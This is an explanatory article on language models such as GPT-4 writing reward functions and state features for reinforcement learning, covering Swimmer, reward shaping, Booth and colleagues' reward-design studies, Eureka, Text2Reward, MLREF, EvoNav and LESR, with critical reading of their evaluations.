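# Language models that write state features and intrinsic rewards for reinforcement learning, and the feedback loop that refines them

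## Rewards and state features before language models wrote them

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and gets a numerical score for the result, and training adjusts the agent to get higher scores. Engineers have usually hand-written the formula for the score and the list of measurements that the agent receives. Since 2023, researchers have asked language models to write both as short programs.

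### The Swimmer task

Swimmer is a standard test task in which a chain of three rigid links with two motorised joints floats in a two-dimensional pool and must move to the right as fast as possible. MuJoCo ("Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact"), a general-purpose physics engine, simulates the motion. The company Roboti first developed MuJoCo, according to Google DeepMind's *Overview* of the software. DeepMind acquired it in October 2021 and released the source code in May 2022. Researchers usually run Swimmer through Gymnasium, a library that gives many such tasks a common interface.

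At every step the agent receives the *state*, a description of the situation at that moment. For Swimmer the state is eight numbers, which the Farama Foundation's *Swimmer* page in the Gymnasium documentation lists in this order:

| Index | Quantity | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | angle of the front tip | rad |
| 1 | angle of the first joint | rad |
| 2 | angle of the second joint | rad |
| 3 | velocity of the tip along the x-axis | m/s |
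| 4 | velocity of the tip along the y-axis | m/s |
| 5 | angular velocity of the front tip | rad/s |
| 6 | angular velocity of the first joint | rad/s |
| 7 | angular velocity of the second joint | rad/s |

Gymnasium deliberately leaves the swimmer's x and y coordinates out of the state by default, which favors a stroke that works the same way anywhere in the pool. So even the standard state reflects a designer's decision about what the agent should see.

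The agent then outputs an *action*: two torques, one per joint, each between −1 and 1 newton metres. The simulator moves forward by 0.04 seconds and returns a *reward*:

$$r = \frac{\Delta x}{0.04} - 0.0001\,(a_1^2 + a_2^2)$$

Here $\Delta x$ is the distance the front tip has moved to the right, so the first term is speed. The second term slightly penalizes effort, subtracting 0.0002 per step when both motors run at full strength. Because this reward comes with the task, researchers call it the *environment reward* or extrinsic reward. An episode always lasts 1,000 steps, or 40 simulated seconds, whatever the swimmer does.

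The rule by which the agent picks an action in each state is its *policy*, usually a neural network. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected *return*, a sum of rewards in which later rewards count for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number at or slightly below 1. Most algorithms also learn a *value function*, an estimate of the return still to come. The common form $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. With a good value function, the agent can tell whether an action was a mistake before the episode ends.

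Work on generated rewards often uses two training algorithms, TD3 and PPO. TD3 (Fujimoto et al., 2018) stores past experience and trains two value networks on it, using the lower of their estimates because learned values tend to be too high. It updates the policy less often than the value networks, shifting it towards actions with higher estimated value. PPO (Schulman et al., 2017) collects a fresh batch of experience with the current policy and makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely. It clips each update to limit how far one batch can move the policy.

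On Swimmer, the discount factor determines which behaviour scores best. With the usual $\gamma = 0.99$, the last of the 1,000 steps has a weight of about 0.00004, and all the weights add up to about 100 full steps, or 4 seconds of the 40-second episode. Franceschetti, Lacoux and colleagues (2022) worked out in *Making Reinforcement Learning Work on Swimmer* that, under this discount, a swimmer does best by throwing its tail forward for a quick burst of speed and then staying stuck. A snake-like stroke starts more slowly and covers far more distance, but most of its reward comes too late to carry much weight.

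Published scores for deep reinforcement learning on Swimmer therefore barely reached 100, with many runs stalling around 40, while search methods that score the whole episode without a discount passed 300. When Franceschetti and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.9999, TD3 and three other algorithms also passed 300. *Policy Evaluation Networks* (2020) had already attributed the weak scores to the discount. A Swimmer result is thus weak evidence about a new reward or state feature unless researchers hold $\gamma$ fixed across the comparison and report its value.

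Franceschetti and colleagues mention another repair, which leaves $\gamma$ alone and moves the point where the simulator measures speed from the swimmer's "neck" to its head, where a thrown tail hardly registers. (Gymnasium's documentation describes the measured point as the front tip already, so the two accounts do not quite match.)

### What engineers added by hand

In Swimmer, the reward at every step gives some information about whether the stroke is working, but many tasks give a reward only on success. A robot arm that receives 1 for putting a block in its place and 0 otherwise may move at random for a very long time before it first succeeds, and until then the reward provides nothing to learn from. *Reward shaping* adds rewards for intermediate progress, such as moving the gripper closer to the block.

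*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a trade-off between rewards that are easy to optimise but drift from the designer's intent and rewards that match the intent but give too little guidance. Shaping, which adds rewards to guide learning, can also change which behaviour is best, although Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of it in 1999 that provably does not.

Shaped rewards are typically sums of several terms, and somebody has to choose the weights. Swimmer has one such weight, the 0.0001 in front of the effort term. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* recommends that users who bring their own robot into the simulator start this weight at 0 and raise it as needed.

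State features are the other handmade part. Take an agent that has to reach a target in a maze, where the state holds only two positions, its own $(x, y)$ and the target's $(x_g, y_g)$. An engineer might append one more number:

$$d = \sqrt{(x - x_g)^2 + (y - y_g)^2}$$

The distance $d$ adds no information, because it can be computed from the four coordinates. But a network given only the coordinates has to approximate this formula from experience before it can predict that being nearer is usually better. If $d$ is also an input, the network can learn that relation almost immediately.

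*LLM-Empowered State Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) opens with this example. With the distance added, the agent learned faster, and after 500 training steps its value function already varied more smoothly across the maze, as measured by the Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope of a function between any two points. A language model wrote this feature, but engineers had long written similar ones themselves. Such a feature is also a guess about the task, and straight-line distance ignores walls, so a dead end right behind the target looks like a good place to be.

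A bad state feature adds an input without changing the training objective, and if the feature is useless, the agent can learn to give it little weight. But a bad reward term changes the objective itself, so a better algorithm will only optimize the wrong objective more effectively.

Researchers often call any added reward *intrinsic*, but in much of the literature the word means a novelty bonus. This is extra reward for doing what the agent has seldom done, regardless of the task. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) point to a simple example in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook. It replaces the reward $r$ with $r + \kappa\sqrt{\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the number of time steps since the agent last tried a given move and $\kappa$ sets the size of the bonus.

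Wang and colleagues' intrinsic reward is task-specific. Code computes a number $r^i$ from the state and the added features, and the agent trains on $r + w \cdot r^i$, where $w$ is a weight. In the maze, $r^i$ could simply be $-d$. This reward is meant to help the networks connect the new features with reward, not to send the agent to unexplored places. From here on, "intrinsic reward" has this task-specific meaning.

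### Rewards that measure the wrong thing

A *specification error* is a difference between what the reward measures and what the designer wanted. *Reward hacking* is earning high reward through such an error without doing what the designer wanted. For example, a robot that gains a point for each step towards a door, and loses nothing for steps away from it, earns the most reward by pacing back and forth without going through it.

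DeepMind researchers attribute this kind of behaviour to a misspecified task, not to a fault in the learning algorithm. Better algorithms can make the problem worse. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found that more capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. The stuck swimmer is a related but milder case, in which the reward formula measured speed well enough but the discount was wrong.

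Designers mostly found such errors by training an agent and watching what it did, then edited the reward. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues asked the teams behind published driving agents how they had designed their rewards. All eight teams that described their process had written a weighted sum and then adjusted the weights or the terms until the agent drove acceptably. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely, only one fully described its reward, discount factor, termination conditions and time step.

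Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners from two companies and two US universities, all of whom had designed a reward within the previous year. Twenty-two (92%) had refined their latest reward by trial and error. Seven had changed the reward function to close a loophole that an agent had exploited. Thirteen had changed the reward because the agent stopped improving too early, and 11 had changed the algorithm or its settings for the same reason (respondents could tick several answers).

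The 92% is often cited alongside a claim that 89% of respondents call their rewards suboptimal. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) attributes this claim to the same survey, but the survey's published questions and answers do not include that figure. The nearest question asked whether respondents had observed suboptimal behaviour after training, and 4 of the 24 answered no, so at most 83% could have said yes. The 92% is reliable for this small sample, but it is better not to use the 89%.

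### Rewards fitted to one algorithm

The survey shows that trial and error is common. To test how it affects the rewards, Booth and colleagues ran experiments on a toy task called Hungry Thirsty. The agent moves on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry. A reward function for this task is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

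The task is simple enough that Booth and colleagues could train agents with 5,196 different rewards, using a basic algorithm called Q-learning. They ranked the rewards by the agents' true scores, then changed the discount factor or the learning rate, trained again and compared the rankings. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and about 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.04 and 0.12. Agents trained with one of the rewards were fed for roughly 94,000 time steps over the whole of training when the discount factor was $\gamma = 0.8$, but for only about 13,000 when it was $\gamma = 0.99$.

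Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. When 107 rewards written by human experts were ranked under PPO and under DDQN, another deep reinforcement learning algorithm, the two rankings had a tau of −0.04. The closest pair, PPO and A2C, had a tau of only 0.25. Under both PPO and A2C, the best reward was the true score with no shaping.

Booth and colleagues call this *overfitting*, by analogy with a model that does well on its training data and badly elsewhere. A reward is overfit when another reward would do worse in the designer's test setting but better across the range of settings that matter. An automatic search that trains every candidate reward with the same algorithm and keeps the winner selects for fit to that algorithm as well as for a good description of the task, and the winning score does not separate the two.

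Experts also overfit their rewards. Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfit. The test was strict, since it counted a case as overfitting if any earlier attempt clearly beat the submitted reward under any of three standard algorithms, including ones the participant might never have used. But some of the gaps were very large. One participant dropped a reward that scored 138,092 under DDQN for one that scored 1,031.

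More basic errors were also common. Only 47% of the participants submitted a reward whose best policy solved the task wherever the food and water lay. The failures usually came from ranking the four conditions by how good each one sounded and assigning rewards to match, as 83% of participants did. One participant gave 1.0 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty, and −1.0 for being both hungry and thirsty.

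The best policy under this reward is to drink forever, even though its ranking of the states looks sensible. The agent maximises the sum of rewards over time, and it collects 0.3 at nearly every step by staying beside the water, while walking to the food risks thirst at −1.0 a step. Of the participants, 97% had shaped their rewards, although every algorithm available to them could learn the task from the true score alone. Hungry Thirsty is a single toy task, so the percentages may not carry over to robots, but designing a correct reward for such a small task should have been easy.

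Automated search for reward functions is older than language models. In 2009, Singh, Lewis and Barto compared reward functions on an earlier version of Hungry Thirsty, judging each by how well agents did when they learned from it. The best one gave a small reward for drinking, as a step towards food. Niekum, Barto and Spector searched for reward functions with genetic programming in 2010, and Faust, Francis and Mehta evolved rewards in 2019. According to Booth and colleagues, these methods usually choose the reward before tuning the rest of the system, such as the network architecture. Since the best reward depends on those other choices, they suggest searching for all of them together.

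## The first reward programs written by language models

In 2023, researchers began asking language models to write reward functions as code. At first the model only chose among reward terms that engineers had already written. By October of that year GPT-4 was writing complete reward programs, while other software trained agents with them and sent back the results so that GPT-4 could revise the programs.

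### Filling in reward templates

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, used GPT-4 twice for each instruction. It first receives the user's request, for instance that a four-legged robot should stand up on two legs, and a template that describes how the robot can move. The template has blanks for numbers and multiple-choice slots, which the model fills in. A second prompt then asks for code that turns the finished description into calls to a fixed set of functions, each of which sets one term of the reward. Every reward therefore has the same form:

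$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i \, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big)$$

Each $r_i$ measures how far the robot is from some target. For body height, $r_i$ is the current height minus the target height $\psi_i$. The function $n_i$ turns that difference into a penalty that is smallest when the difference is zero, and $w_i$ sets how much the penalty counts. Engineers wrote the terms $r_i$, and the language model chooses the targets and the weights.

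This system uses a planner, MuJoCo MPC (for "model predictive control"), instead of learning a policy. The planner computes a short sequence of actions, sends it to the robot, and plans again at the next control step. The user sees the result immediately and can correct it in words. Four successive instructions were enough to make a simulated quadruped stand up and moonwalk.

Yu and colleagues tested the system on 17 tasks with the quadruped and a robot arm with a five-fingered hand. They drew 10 responses per task and ran each response 50 times. The system handled about 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for a baseline in which the model combined ready-made movement commands. The written description of the motion helped. Without it, when asked to open a drawer, GPT-4 often wrote a reward for the drawer being open but none for moving the hand to the handle.

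Fixed terms make the output predictable, but somebody has to write a new template for each type of robot, and the reward cannot change partway through a task. Yu and colleagues suggested that later work look for a reliable way to design rewards from scratch.

### Free-form reward code

Three months later, *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) dropped the fixed terms. Its prompt describes the environment as a set of Python classes, with the robot's and the objects' positions as typed variables, and lists some helper functions. GPT-4 writes an ordinary Python function, which can use if-statements to apply one formula while the gripper approaches a cube and another once it holds the cube. The function can also use point clouds to describe the surfaces of objects that no single point represents well, such as chairs. Sending the error message back to the model when the code crashed cut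 the error rate from 10% to nearly zero.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains an agent on the resulting reward. On 13 of 17 simulated manipulation tasks, the generated rewards did about as well as the experts' rewards or better, in both success rate and learning speed. Xie and colleagues also adapted the Language to Rewards prompt to reinforcement learning, and it worked on only two tasks in one of their two manipulation benchmarks.

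The researchers also trained six locomotion behaviours that had no expert reward, such as a backflip for a one-legged robot. Success rates were between 94% and 100%, though the researchers judged success themselves by watching 100 recordings per task.

On a cabinet-door task, one generated reward outperformed the expert's. It left out the last stage, in which the robot steadies the door, and the shorter task was easier to learn. This is an improvement only if the user doesn't need the door to be steady.

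*Text2Reward* already had a human feedback loop. After each training run, someone watches a video of the agent and describes what went wrong, and GPT-4 revises the code. On a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised success from zero to nearly 100% when the first program was reasonably good. Weaker first programs improved less. Feedback also clarified an ambiguous instruction. When GPT-4 was asked to make a four-legged robot lie down, it wrote a reward that left the robot upside down, and one sentence about the torso fixed the problem. The researchers wrote the comments themselves, seeing only the videos and learning curves.

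### How Eureka searches for a reward

Eureka, from Ma and colleagues, replaces the person watching videos with training statistics. It treats reward design as a search with two levels, following a definition by Singh, Lewis and Barto. The environment $M$ consists of the states, the actions and the rules by which one state leads to the next. A learning algorithm $A_M$ takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy trained on it. A success metric $F$, which Ma and colleagues call the fitness function, gives each policy a score. The aim is to find

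$$R^* = \arg\max_R \; F\big(A_M(R)\big)$$

The agent maximises $R$, while the outer search maximises $F$. The search can evaluate $F$ only on a trained policy, so every evaluation requires a training run. For a humanoid that has to run, $F$ is forward speed. For most of the hand tasks, $F$ is 1 if the object ends up where it should and 0 otherwise.

GPT-4 receives a one-sentence or one-paragraph description of the task and part of the environment's source code. A script extracts the part that computes the agent's observations and leaves out any existing reward. Variable names in this code, such as `fingertip_pos`, show which quantities the reward can use. The rest of the prompt is general advice and a required output format, with no template or example reward for the task. The reward function must return both the total reward and the value of each component.

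One run of the search repeats this cycle five times:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs from the same prompt.
2. The system trains one agent with each program, using PPO, and computes $F$ for the resulting policies.
3. It picks the program with the highest score and writes a text summary of how training went.
4. GPT-4 receives that program and its summary, and the next 16 programs are modified versions of it.

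The search returns the best program from any round. Ma and colleagues run it five times for each task, which produces 5 × 5 × 16 = 400 reward programs. Each run takes less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors.

Sampling 16 programs at once also makes it likely that at least one runs. If half of all first attempts crashed, the chance that all 16 crashed would be about 1 in 65,000. In practice, every task had at least one working program in its first round.

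To save space in the prompt, the system keeps only the best program from the last round and that program's summary, so GPT-4 has no record of what failed two rounds ago. The next round starts from that program even when an earlier round produced a better one.

Ma and colleagues call the summary in step 3 *reward reflection*. It lists the value of every reward component, and of $F$, at about ten checkpoints during training. The final score alone shows how good a reward is, but not which part to change. The prompt also gives rules of thumb for interpreting the values. If success stays near zero, the model should rewrite the whole function. If a component hardly changes during training, the agent is failing to optimise it, and the model should rescale it, rewrite it or drop it. If one component is far larger than the rest, the model should shrink it.

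GPT-4 applied these rules in a humanoid run. The reward had a speed component, which rose from 1 to about 200 during training, and a posture component, which stayed at about 3.3. GPT-4 identified the posture component as nearly constant and rescaled both. The new speed component would be about 3 at a speed where the old one was 200. GPT-4 also added a penalty for energy use, and the score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

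### Three edits to one reward

Ma and colleagues illustrate the kinds of change with a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. Let $\delta$ be a measure of how far the object's orientation is from the target, $d$ the distance from the nearest fingertip to the object, and $\omega$ the speed at which the object rotates. The first program and its later version compare as follows:

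| Part | First program | Later program |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | $e^{-20\delta}$ | $e^{-30\delta}$ |
| Distance | $d$ | $e^{-10d}$, limited to between 0 and 1 |
| Spin penalty | none | $e^{-5(\omega - 0.5)}$ if $\omega > 0.5$, otherwise 0 |
| Total | rotation + distance | 0.5 × rotation + 0.3 × distance − 0.2 × spin penalty |

The second version changes the constant in the rotation term, so the reward falls faster as the object turns away from the target. It also corrects the distance term with a new formula, because the first version adds $d$ itself and so gives the hand more reward for keeping its fingertips away from the object. Finally, it adds a spin penalty.

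The penalty, however, is largest just above the threshold of 0.5 and shrinks as the object spins faster, which is the opposite of what its name suggests. At $\omega = 1.5$ it is below 0.01. GPT-4 makes the same mistake in a full record of one revision on this task, where it describes its new term as a penalty for large angular velocities, but the formula gives almost no penalty at high speed.

The score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43. Eureka trains only one agent per program during the search, so a difference of this size could be chance. The odd penalty could also have helped for some other reason. Either way, the search keeps programs that score well on $F$ and does not check whether the code matches its description.

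### Results on 29 tasks

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka with the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on 29 simulated tasks with 10 types of robot. Nine tasks came with the Isaac Gym simulator and ranged from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid run. The other 20 came from the Dexterity benchmark, in which two robot hands work together, for example to open a bottle or stack blocks. They compared Eureka's rewards with those that came with the benchmarks, which were written by the researchers who designed the tasks.

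Eureka's rewards matched or beat the experts' on all 9 Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks, which is 24 of 29, or 83%. The headline claim that Eureka outperformed the experts' rewards on 83% of the tasks therefore counts ties as wins.

The average gain was 52%, on a scale that sets the expert's reward at 1 and training directly on the success metric at 0:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{F_{\text{method}} - F_{\text{sparse}}}{|F_{\text{human}} - F_{\text{sparse}}|}$$

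Some scores on this scale are very high. One reward for opening a cabinet scored 11.98, mainly because the expert's reward did little better than the success metric alone. Ma and colleagues therefore limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. This stops a few tasks from dominating the average, but a reward that did much worse than the success metric alone counts as 0.

Templates did much worse on the harder tasks. For the humanoid, the Language to Rewards baseline set a torso height, a speed and a heading with three function calls, and scored 0. Ma and colleagues had built the baseline's terms from parts of the experts' rewards where they could, so the quality of those terms is unlikely to explain the poor result.

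The search can also start from a person's reward instead of GPT-4's first attempt. In a task with a kettle and a bucket, the expert's reward led to 11% success, and the best revision after one step reached 91%. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are less skilled at turning them into a reward. On all the tasks they tried, starting the search from the human reward worked better than using the human reward alone or running the ordinary search.

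The best-known demonstration was a simulated hand spinning a pen. Eureka wrote the reward, but training needed two stages. The agent first learned to turn the pen to random orientations, then to move it through a fixed sequence of them. Agents trained on only one stage could not complete a single spin.

Two ablations tested the feedback loop. In one, GPT-4 wrote 32 programs in a single round, as many as Eureka tests in its first two rounds. Two rounds with feedback gave better results on both benchmarks, though this provides little evidence about rounds three to five. In the other, the summary contained only the success metric at each checkpoint, without the component values. The average normalised score on the Isaac tasks fell by 28.6%, with the largest losses on robots with many joints. Since the model still received the scores, this is direct evidence that the component values helped.

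### Are the generated rewards new?

Ma and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 was simply reproducing known rewards by computing the generated and human rewards at every step of a training run and correlating the two. Most correlations on the Isaac tasks were weak, and they were lower on harder tasks. A few were negative even though the generated reward worked better than the human one. The cabinet reward that scored 11.98 had a correlation of −0.30 with the expert's, and a robot hand reward with a normalised score of 1.45 had a correlation of −0.26.

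The low correlations suggest that GPT-4 was not copying. Ma and colleagues also read the negative ones as new design principles that may run against human intuition. The code for the hand offers a simpler explanation. It represents each orientation as a quaternion, a list of four numbers, then multiplies the object's and the target's lists entry by entry and adds the results. This sum is 1 or −1 when the orientations match, because each orientation has two equivalent quaternions, and 0 when they are half a turn apart. A comment in the code wrongly describes the sum as a distance.

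As a result, the rotation term is 1 both when the sum is 1 and when the object is half a turn away from the target. It reaches its maximum of about 1.65 when the sum is −1, which is also a correct orientation. An agent that maximizes the term solves the task, so the reward works, but probably by luck.

### What the comparison with experts leaves open

The final comparison trained agents on every reward with PPO settings that the benchmark designers had tuned for the human rewards. This probably put Eureka at a disadvantage. Ma and colleagues noticed that the learning curves for the generated rewards were less smooth and suspected that the settings were the cause. The experiment therefore does not show how the rewards would compare if each had its own settings. In Booth and colleagues' experiments on Hungry Thirsty, the ranking of rewards changed with the algorithm and the discount factor,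 which suggests that the answer could differ from task to task.

The choice of metric worked in Eureka's favour. The search picked the best of 400 programs by $F$, and $F$ then decided the comparison. Each expert reward entered as it stood. For the final test, Ma and colleagues trained five new agents on each reward, so a single lucky run cannot explain the results. But the simulator, the algorithm and the metric were the same in the search and in the test. The results show that an automatic search can find rewards that score well on a given metric. They do not show that GPT-4 designs better rewards than an expert with the same number of attempts, or that the resulting behaviour is better in ways $F$ does not measure. (The experiments in which people gave Eureka written feedback bear on that last point and come up later.)

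The task descriptions could also be wrong. For the DoorCloseOutward task, GPT-4 received the benchmark's official text word for word, and that text asks for a closed door to be opened. When the prompt contains an error like that, only the scores give correct information about the goal.

### Reusing parts of a reward

Later methods mostly keep Eureka's loop and change one part of it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, changed what the loop carries from one round to the next. In Eureka, a useful term can disappear when the model rewrites the program around it. MLREF stores each term as a named module in a permanent pool, and every reward is a weighted sum of modules from the pool:

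$$R(s,a) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, m_k(s,a)$$

In each round, the language model proposes adding, deleting, modifying or rewriting particular modules, and produces three variants of the pool. The system trains an agent with a reward from each variant. It discards variants that score too far below the best result so far and merges the rest. If none is good enough, it goes back to the previous pool and tells the model what failed. Unlike in Eureka, a bad round therefore cannot make the next one worse.

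The weights come partly from the language model's estimate of each module's importance and partly from how each module's value correlates with the agent's performance over the course of training, allowing for a delay between the two. This correlation is a rough guide, because a module's value can rise along with performance even when other modules cause all of the improvement.

Liu and colleagues compared MLREF with Eureka and with RF-Agent, which organises the search for rewards as a tree, on 17 tasks of the same kinds. On seven "locomotion" tasks, a group that also includes two robot hands and an arm opening a cabinet, MLREF's average normalised score was 25.2% above that of the better of the other two methods. Much of this lead probably comes from the cabinet task, where success rose from 70% to nearly 100%. On one of the robot hands, MLREF scored 11.75 against Eureka's 17.11. On ten manipulation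 tasks, MLREF's average was 6.6% higher, but it had the best result on only two.

All three methods had about 80 training runs per task. MLREF divided them among three independent searches and kept the best result, while Eureka used them all in a single search, without the restarts used in the original Eureka experiments. Some of the difference may therefore be due to the restarts.

In ablations on three tasks, removing the pool lowered performance to 73% of the full method's on average. Replacing the language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with the older GPT-4o lowered it to 41%, a larger drop than removing any part of the method caused. Comparisons between reward-design methods that use different language models are therefore hard to interpret.

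### Testing candidates more cheaply

Training an agent for every candidate reward program is the most compute-intensive part of the loop. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation for robots that have to cross a crowd. It keeps eight reward programs and tests them in three ways, each requiring more computation than the last.

The test that uses the least compute involves no training. The system has 100 recorded scenes with 10 different robot paths through each. Simple rules rank the paths by success first, then progress towards the goal, then collisions. The candidate reward ranks the same paths, and its score is the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when the orders are identical. The system runs ten rounds of this test, and each round takes minutes on an ordinary processor. In the next 16 rounds, it trains a small policy with each candidate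 for 8,000 steps. It trains full policies, for 10 million steps each, only in the last three rounds. The 128 small runs together use about a tenth as many steps as one full run.

Among people who changed their goals on the way, robots trained on the final reward reached their own goal in 93.2% of episodes, compared with 86.7% with Eureka and 89.4% with the hand-written reward from CrowdNav++, an established navigation method. All three used the same network. The search took 9.2 GPU hours, 74% less than CARD, which also filters candidates before training and had a success rate of 91.4%.

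But the share of time the robots spent in places where people were about to walk also rose, from 4.2% with the hand-written reward to 7.7% with EvoNav's, even though EvoNav's language model received this figure after every training round. Eureka's and CARD's rewards raised it to a little over 7%.

The method depends on tests that use little compute ranking rewards in roughly the same order as tests that use more. Zhao and colleagues show that scores are distributed similarly in all three stages, but this is weak evidence because individual programs could have changed places without changing the distribution. The results by stage are more useful. Success was already 92.9% after the small policies alone. Full training then lowered the collision rate from 5.9% to 4.5%, while the share of episodes that ran out of time rose from 1.4% to 2.3%.

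### Rewards for each subtask

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, gave up the repeated rounds and asked the model for something easier to write than a reward. In one call, GPT-4o splits the task into subtasks, such as moving to an object and grasping it. It writes a function that works out from the state which subtask the agent is on, and a function $\Phi(s)$ that measures overall progress. The reward is then

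$$R_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) + b \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{success}]$$

where $b$ is a bonus for completing the task. The agent earns reward for changes in progress, which is the form of shaping that Ng, Harada and Russell proved leaves the best behaviour unchanged. It also receives a description of the current subtask as an extra input, so the method changes both the reward and the state.

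On Meta-World and ManiSkill, two benchmarks for robot arms, the method did better than *Text2Reward* and the experts' rewards on nearly every task. On two of the harder tasks, lifting a peg upright and taking an object out of a hole, it succeeded almost every time, while every baseline succeeded less than 15% of the time. Eureka was not among the baselines, so the results do not show that one call to a language model with this structure can replace a search like Eureka's.

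In an ablation, Zhang and colleagues used $\Phi$ itself as the reward. Success rose and then fell, while the agent's total reward kept rising. Their example program for picking up an object and placing it at a goal suggests one way this can happen. Progress is between 2 and 3 as the object gets close to the goal, but a coding error in the last subtask sets it to 1. An agent that earned $\Phi$ at every step would get more reward by holding the object just short of the goal than by finishing. When the reward is the change in $\Phi$, holding the object there earns nothing, so the error does much less harm.

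## One prompt for state features and an intrinsic reward

Eureka and the other early reward-writing systems did not change the agent's inputs. GPT-4 could combine the existing variables into almost any reward formula, but the policy and the value function still received the list of numbers chosen by the benchmark's designers. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026) point out that such methods can't help when learning fails because the inputs lack necessary information or present it badly. In *Designing Observation and Action Models for Efficient Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) still describe observation design as "relatively underexplored" compared with reward design.

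Wang and colleagues presented LESR ("LLM-Empowered State Representation") at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024. The method prompts GPT-4 for new state features to use as inputs, then for a reward that must build on those features.

Earlier work had also used language models to add to an agent's state, but with outside information. Da and colleagues (2023) used one to supply details about road conditions for traffic control, and Shek and colleagues (2023) used one to describe rough ground to walking robots. LESR computes every feature from numbers the agent already has. Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation, because a formula over the state may be unable to recover important information that the state leaves out.

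### What the first prompt contains

The first prompt is about a page long, with blanks for the details of each task.

| Part | Content | For Swimmer |
|---|---|---|
| Task description | text from the task's official documentation | a chain of links that should move right as fast as possible |
| State details | the number of entries in the state and the meaning of each | `s[0]` is the angle of the front tip, and so on up to `s[7]` |
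| Role instruction | a request for task-related features computed from the state, and for a reward that uses them | the same for every task |
| Required output | a skeleton of two empty Python functions | the same for every task |

The two functions have these signatures:

```python
def revise_state(s):              # returns updated_s
def intrinsic_reward(updated_s):  # returns one number
```

The first function takes the raw state and returns it with new features appended. The second takes this longer array and returns the intrinsic reward. Swimmer's raw state fills positions 0 to 7, so the new features start at `updated_s[8]`. The prompt requires the reward to use the new features and recommends that it also use some of the original entries.

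This format is narrower than Eureka's, whose rewards can use any state or action variable that the environment code exposes. A LESR reward depends on a single state, without the action or the previous state, so on Swimmer it cannot exactly reproduce either term of the environment reward. Displacement requires two positions, and the state contains none. The effort penalty requires the torques, which are actions. The forward velocity in `s[3]` is the closest substitute for displacement, but effort has no good substitute.

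The format also identifies state variables by position instead of name. Eureka's prompt contains variables such as `fingertip_pos`, while LESR's code has to use indices such as `s[3]` or `s[5:]`, so the language model must keep track of what each position holds. This makes it easier to write a program that runs without errors but computes the wrong thing.

The template has no blank for the environment's source code, the reward formula or the learning algorithm, so any information the prompt gives GPT-4 about them has to come from the documentation text, which can be wrong. The text in LESR's MuJoCo prompts comes from the Farama Foundation's older Gym documentation, which gives Swimmer's forward reward as the position before the action minus the position after it. That difference is positive when the swimmer moves left. The Foundation's current page has the terms in the correct order. This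 error may never have reached GPT-4, since the template has no blank for the reward formula, but an error in the list of state entries would have been copied into the prompt.

### How the two functions enter training

GPT-4 answers the prompt six times, and the system trains a separate agent with each pair of functions. Wang and colleagues write $F$ for the part of `revise_state` that computes the new features, and $G$ for the intrinsic reward. Every step of training then goes as follows:

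1. The simulator returns the raw state $s$.
2. The training program computes the features $F(s)$ and appends them to $s$.
3. The policy chooses an action from the combined list.
4. The simulator carries out the action and returns the environment reward $r$.
5. The training program computes the intrinsic reward $G(s, F(s))$, and the agent learns from the sum $r + w \cdot G(s, F(s))$.

The learning algorithm is TD3, and its value networks receive the combined list too. The weight $w$ is 0.02 on the MuJoCo tasks and 0.2 on the tasks from Gym-Robotics, a collection of mazes and manipulation tasks.

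Both functions are ordinary Python code, so training makes no calls to the language model. The system calls GPT-4 only between rounds, to get improved versions. Wang and colleagues contrast this with systems in which a language model chooses subgoals or actions and so must run for as long as the agent does. A trained LESR agent no longer needs $G$, but it still needs $F$ to compute the extra inputs to its networks.

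Wang and colleagues express the whole search as one objective:

$$\max_{F,G}\;\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(r_t + w\, G\big(s_t, F(s_t)\big)\Big)\right]$$

The inner maximisation is ordinary training, in which the agent looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return for a given pair of functions. The outer maximisation looks for the best pair. Taken literally, it would prefer a $G$ that returned a million at every step to any useful reward, so the formula only makes sense if the search compares candidates by a score that leaves out $G$. Eureka's definition avoids this problem by separating the reward from the success metric. In LESR's published results, the score is the accumulated reward on MuJoCo and the success rate on Gym-Robotics.

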